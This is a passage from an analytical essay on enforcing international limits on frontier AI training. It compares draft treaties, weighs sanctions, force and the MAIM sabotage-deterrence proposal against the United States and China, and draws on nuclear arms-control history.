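| Miotti | Cap on training, possession and use | Governments report on themselves | Reports to the UN Security Council | Left to later talks |
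| *A Narrow Path* | Cap and licenses | Inspectors and searches, but no tracking from the factory | Remote off-switches | International institutions in a later phase |
| Aguirre | Cap, speed limit and licenses | Chip register and production tracking, but no searches | Remote off-switches | An agency that could lower the cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Example cap | Inspectors and production tracking, but no searches | Chips that need a license to run | Experts who would revise the cap |
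| Scholefield and colleagues | Pause if the risk becomes unacceptable | Judgments by AI safety institutes | The pause itself | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | Cap, cluster limit and research bans | Detailed, but two states can veto challenge inspections | Optional penalties, and force without a vote | Two-member council and technical body |
| If Anyone Builds It | The same, with wider research bans | Detailed, with inspections by majority vote | The same | 15-member council, conference and agency |

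Miotti's treaty sets out rules but only names the monitoring and the organization. *A Narrow Path* and the plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues include rules and part of the monitoring. The off-switches and licenses in those three plans can stop a run on chips that still obey them, but they do not penalize a government that has found a way around them. Scholefield and colleagues rely on an organization to decide when the main rule applies. The two MIRI-related treaties describe rules, monitoring and an organization in detail, though one of them gives the United States and China a veto that lets them refuse the most important inspections.

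Sanctions are the weakest part of all three treaty texts. Miotti's has none. The other two list possible penalties without saying which violation would bring which penalty, how long it would last or who would bear its cost. None of the three has anything like the Iran deal's snapback sanctions. The most definite provision is the permission to use force, which is also the response governments would find hardest to use against a nuclear power.

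*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says that if the parties could not switch off one another's chips, material penalties would restrain the great powers only slightly, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

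## Could anyone punish the United States or China for breaking a limit?

The draft treaties leave the penalties vague, so a government tempted to break a limit would have to guess what others could do about it. They could respond to a violation by the United States or China by resuming their own training, imposing trade or financial sanctions, cutting off chips, or sabotaging or attacking the project. A penalty will deter a violation only if it takes effect before breakout, harms the violator more than cheating benefits it, and is one the punisher would actually carry out. The table gives rough judgments.

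| Penalty | In effect before breakout? | Costs more than the gain? | Would others do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming training | Only if they can catch up | Not if the violator expects to win the race | Probably, unless they fear the race more |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Rarely | Not if the violator expects lasting dominance | Yes, but perhaps not for long |
| Cutting off chips | No, because installed chips keep working | Unlikely | Yes against China, probably not against the United States |
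| Sabotage | Yes, if they know the site and have prepared | Only if it stops the project | Plausibly |
| Military force | Yes, if they know the site | Probably | Doubtful, since both countries have nuclear weapons |

### Resuming the race

The usual penalty in arms control is to stop complying too, as the United States did when it left the INF missile treaty. A state can do this without allies or a vote. It works fairly well between roughly equal rivals, because the violator gives up its head start and enters a race it could lose.

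A violator that is already ahead loses less if the limit collapses. In the earlier repeated-game example, each government valued a race at 1, and the limit could survive six quarters of unpunished cheating. A leader that valued the race at 2, because it expected to win, would cheat if it expected to go unpunished for more than three quarters. The collapse of the limit would not punish a leader that valued the race at 3 or more.

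The end of a pause in nuclear testing put the less prepared side at a disadvantage. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 without signing a treaty. On August 30, 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but it was not ready to resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

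After the 1963 treaty banned atmospheric nuclear tests, the United States kept staff and equipment ready to restart them. States in an AI pause could similarly keep a research team together and their chips in working order. But the same readiness would let a state cheat quickly, so its rival would have reason to object.

### Sanctions on a large economy

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut much of their trade with it. Russia's economy shrank by no more than about 2% that year and grew again in 2023, and Russia continued the war. China's economy is several times larger, so sanctions on it would do more damage to the countries that imposed them.

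In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, and by mid-May they had agreed to cut most of them. But only trade was at stake, and a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might hold out longer. Sanctions also seldom do serious harm to a large economy within 59 days, the time in which the Omaha data center could finish a 10^27 FLOP run.

Some shortages do damage sooner. Within weeks of China's restrictions on rare earth exports in April 2025, several carmakers in other countries had halted some production because they lacked magnets. Such pressure might bring a government back to negotiations, but it would not stop chips already running.

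If the United States broke the limit, China would probably have to punish it almost alone. Most of the other countries with leverage are American allies, and much of the world's trade is done in dollars.

### Military force

A missile could reach a known data center within hours, but Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organization RAND, doubts that a threat to launch one is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Attacking only the site training a forbidden model would take much less force, though the owner might then move the training elsewhere.

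Leaders have refused to take this kind of risk before. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. They asked the Soviet Union about acting together, got no support and did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China now has hundreds of nuclear weapons to retaliate with, when it had none then. But India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other's air bases in May 2025 and stopped after four days. An attack on a nuclear power does not always lead to nuclear war, but no leader could count on that.

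Leaders' willingness to act would also depend on what they believed about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI breakthrough. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Leaders who shared that belief would be more likely to carry out a threat, and to do so before checking the evidence properly.

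### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Sabotage is easier to threaten than open attack, and one proposal would rely on it with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project first. They want governments to turn this likely reaction into an orderly system of deterrence.

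The rivals would start with espionage and covert sabotage of training runs, and could escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers. The main suggested trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that under MAIM, states would instead act before a rival finished its project, so they would not need weapons that could survive a first strike. The risk of sabotage could also deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

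Oscar Delaney, who has written about MAIM for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts rough odds on this. In his review of the debate, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, uses the example of China trying to stop the United States:

- He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it.
- If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks would delay American AI by at least six months.
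- If that happened too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can still doubt that all three hold.

It is also uncertain how much harm sabotage could do. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), expects it to delay a project more often than stop it. Developers monitor a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Destroying 11% of the chips at the Omaha site would lengthen a 59-day run to 66 days. Stretching the run to a year would require destroying 84% of them. Abecassis adds that in tabletop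 exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly.

A penalty that only stops the project may not deter a state from starting it. Iskander Rehman and his RAND colleagues, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its program whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. In the earlier payoffs, suppose sabotage lowers a violator's payoff from 5 to 3, the same as if it had complied. If sabotage works half the time, cheating is still the better choice unless successful sabotage also makes the violator lose another 2, such as the money it spent on the project. If sabotage works 80% of the time, an extra loss of 0.5 is enough.

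Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and threats aimed at the riskiest kinds of research might push it towards safer ones. That would slow a race and perhaps make it safer, but it would not enforce a limit.

### Unclear triggers, hidden projects and war

Everyone can recognize a nuclear launch, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Abecassis adds that recursive self-improvement might move too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years, and that vague warnings can deter. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive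 cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The power grid is only a partial parallel, because companies don't disable power grids in the course of improving their products, while AI companies are handing over more of their research to AI as part of normal business. A compute cap would provide the clear line that MAIM lacks, and would set it much earlier. MIRI's essay similarly favors a trigger at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute.

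Rivals also have to detect a violation before they can stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimates how hard this is. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

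*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that projects may become very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and Khoja say that such protection would slow the builder down and alert its rivals. Their answer is convincing for the giant sites that a superintelligence project would probably need today. It does not work for a small hidden site, because rivals would not see the protection being added.

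The most serious worry is war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues predict that each side would watch the other so anxiously that misreadings would become likely, and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". War on the Rocks describes one such misreading from the spring of 2026, when a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly led to war between the United States and China. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war even by sabotaging a data center remotely.

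Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence causes these dangers, and that states would attack each other's projects with or without MAIM. They argue that agreed steps and regular talks would at least make the attacks less reckless. Their reply holds if leaders already believe that a rival's superintelligence would destroy them, but Mazarr thinks they don't. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and on his reading, Chinese experts don't see a moment of decisive disadvantage approaching. If he is right, announcing a policy of sabotage could create the fear it was supposed to manage.

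Research at RAND in 2026 has moved away from threats. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States protect its own by hardening, dispersing and concealing them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, rather than racing to AGI or restricting progress towards it.

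Making data centers more resilient would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make any limit on training harder to enforce. Dispersed and concealed data centers would be the hardest for satellites and inspectors to find, and nobody could quickly disable them after a breach. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should keep data centers remote and somewhat vulnerable, and that anyone who prefers the race should harden them.

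### Would the threat of force hold an agreement together?

The best argument for combining a treaty with threats is that wary rivals will not hold back unless they can stop a cheater. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments would have little reason to accept inspections without the pressure of deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that threats alone might lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects, but that this would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's work well enough.

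The argument against is that declaring a facility tells potential attackers where it is. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger, secret nuclear program that inspectors missed until 1991. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA within weeks, and inspectors lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. In both cases, the attacks damaged facilities but left outsiders knowing less about the country's nuclear program.

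A state that intended to comply would also worry about being attacked by mistake. Suppose that joining carried a 1% chance each quarter of a mistaken attack that reduced the state's payoff by 200, forty times the largest payoff in the earlier table. Complying would then be worth 1 instead of 3, no better than an unrestrained race. But if the same attack were just as likely during a race, racing would be worth −1 and the state should still join. So whether threats of force keep states out of an agreement depends largely on whether they expect to be attacked even without an agreement, and Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree about that.

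The parties would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack if they agreed on what counts as proof of a breach before anyone used force, and if they confined any attack to AI hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows strikes without a vote, which leaves that risk high. Force would work better for making members comply than for making the United States or China sign, because neither could safely be forced into an agreement.

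### The objection about power

An agreement strong enough to stop a great power would also give governments much more power over everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse its monitoring of chips and tracking of researchers.

They reply that having no agreement would be much worse. If someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, they argue, control over the most powerful technology might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". An agreement would leave time to build institutions that could prevent this. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

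The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance for a long time to prevent a concentration of power that was not imminent. If its makers could not control it, nobody would hold the power that Scher and colleagues warn about, and the case for the agreement would rest on preventing catastrophe instead.

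American courts and newspapers could expose some abuses of a researcher registry, but China's government would face few such checks. Existing AI models can already help with surveillance, and the draft would let governments keep using them. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that constraining AI would lock in the present balance of power and give up a chance to make the world more democratic. Someone who trusted American leaders with superintelligence would count that as a loss, but it is hard to see why the Chinese government would sign an agreement that kept the chance open.
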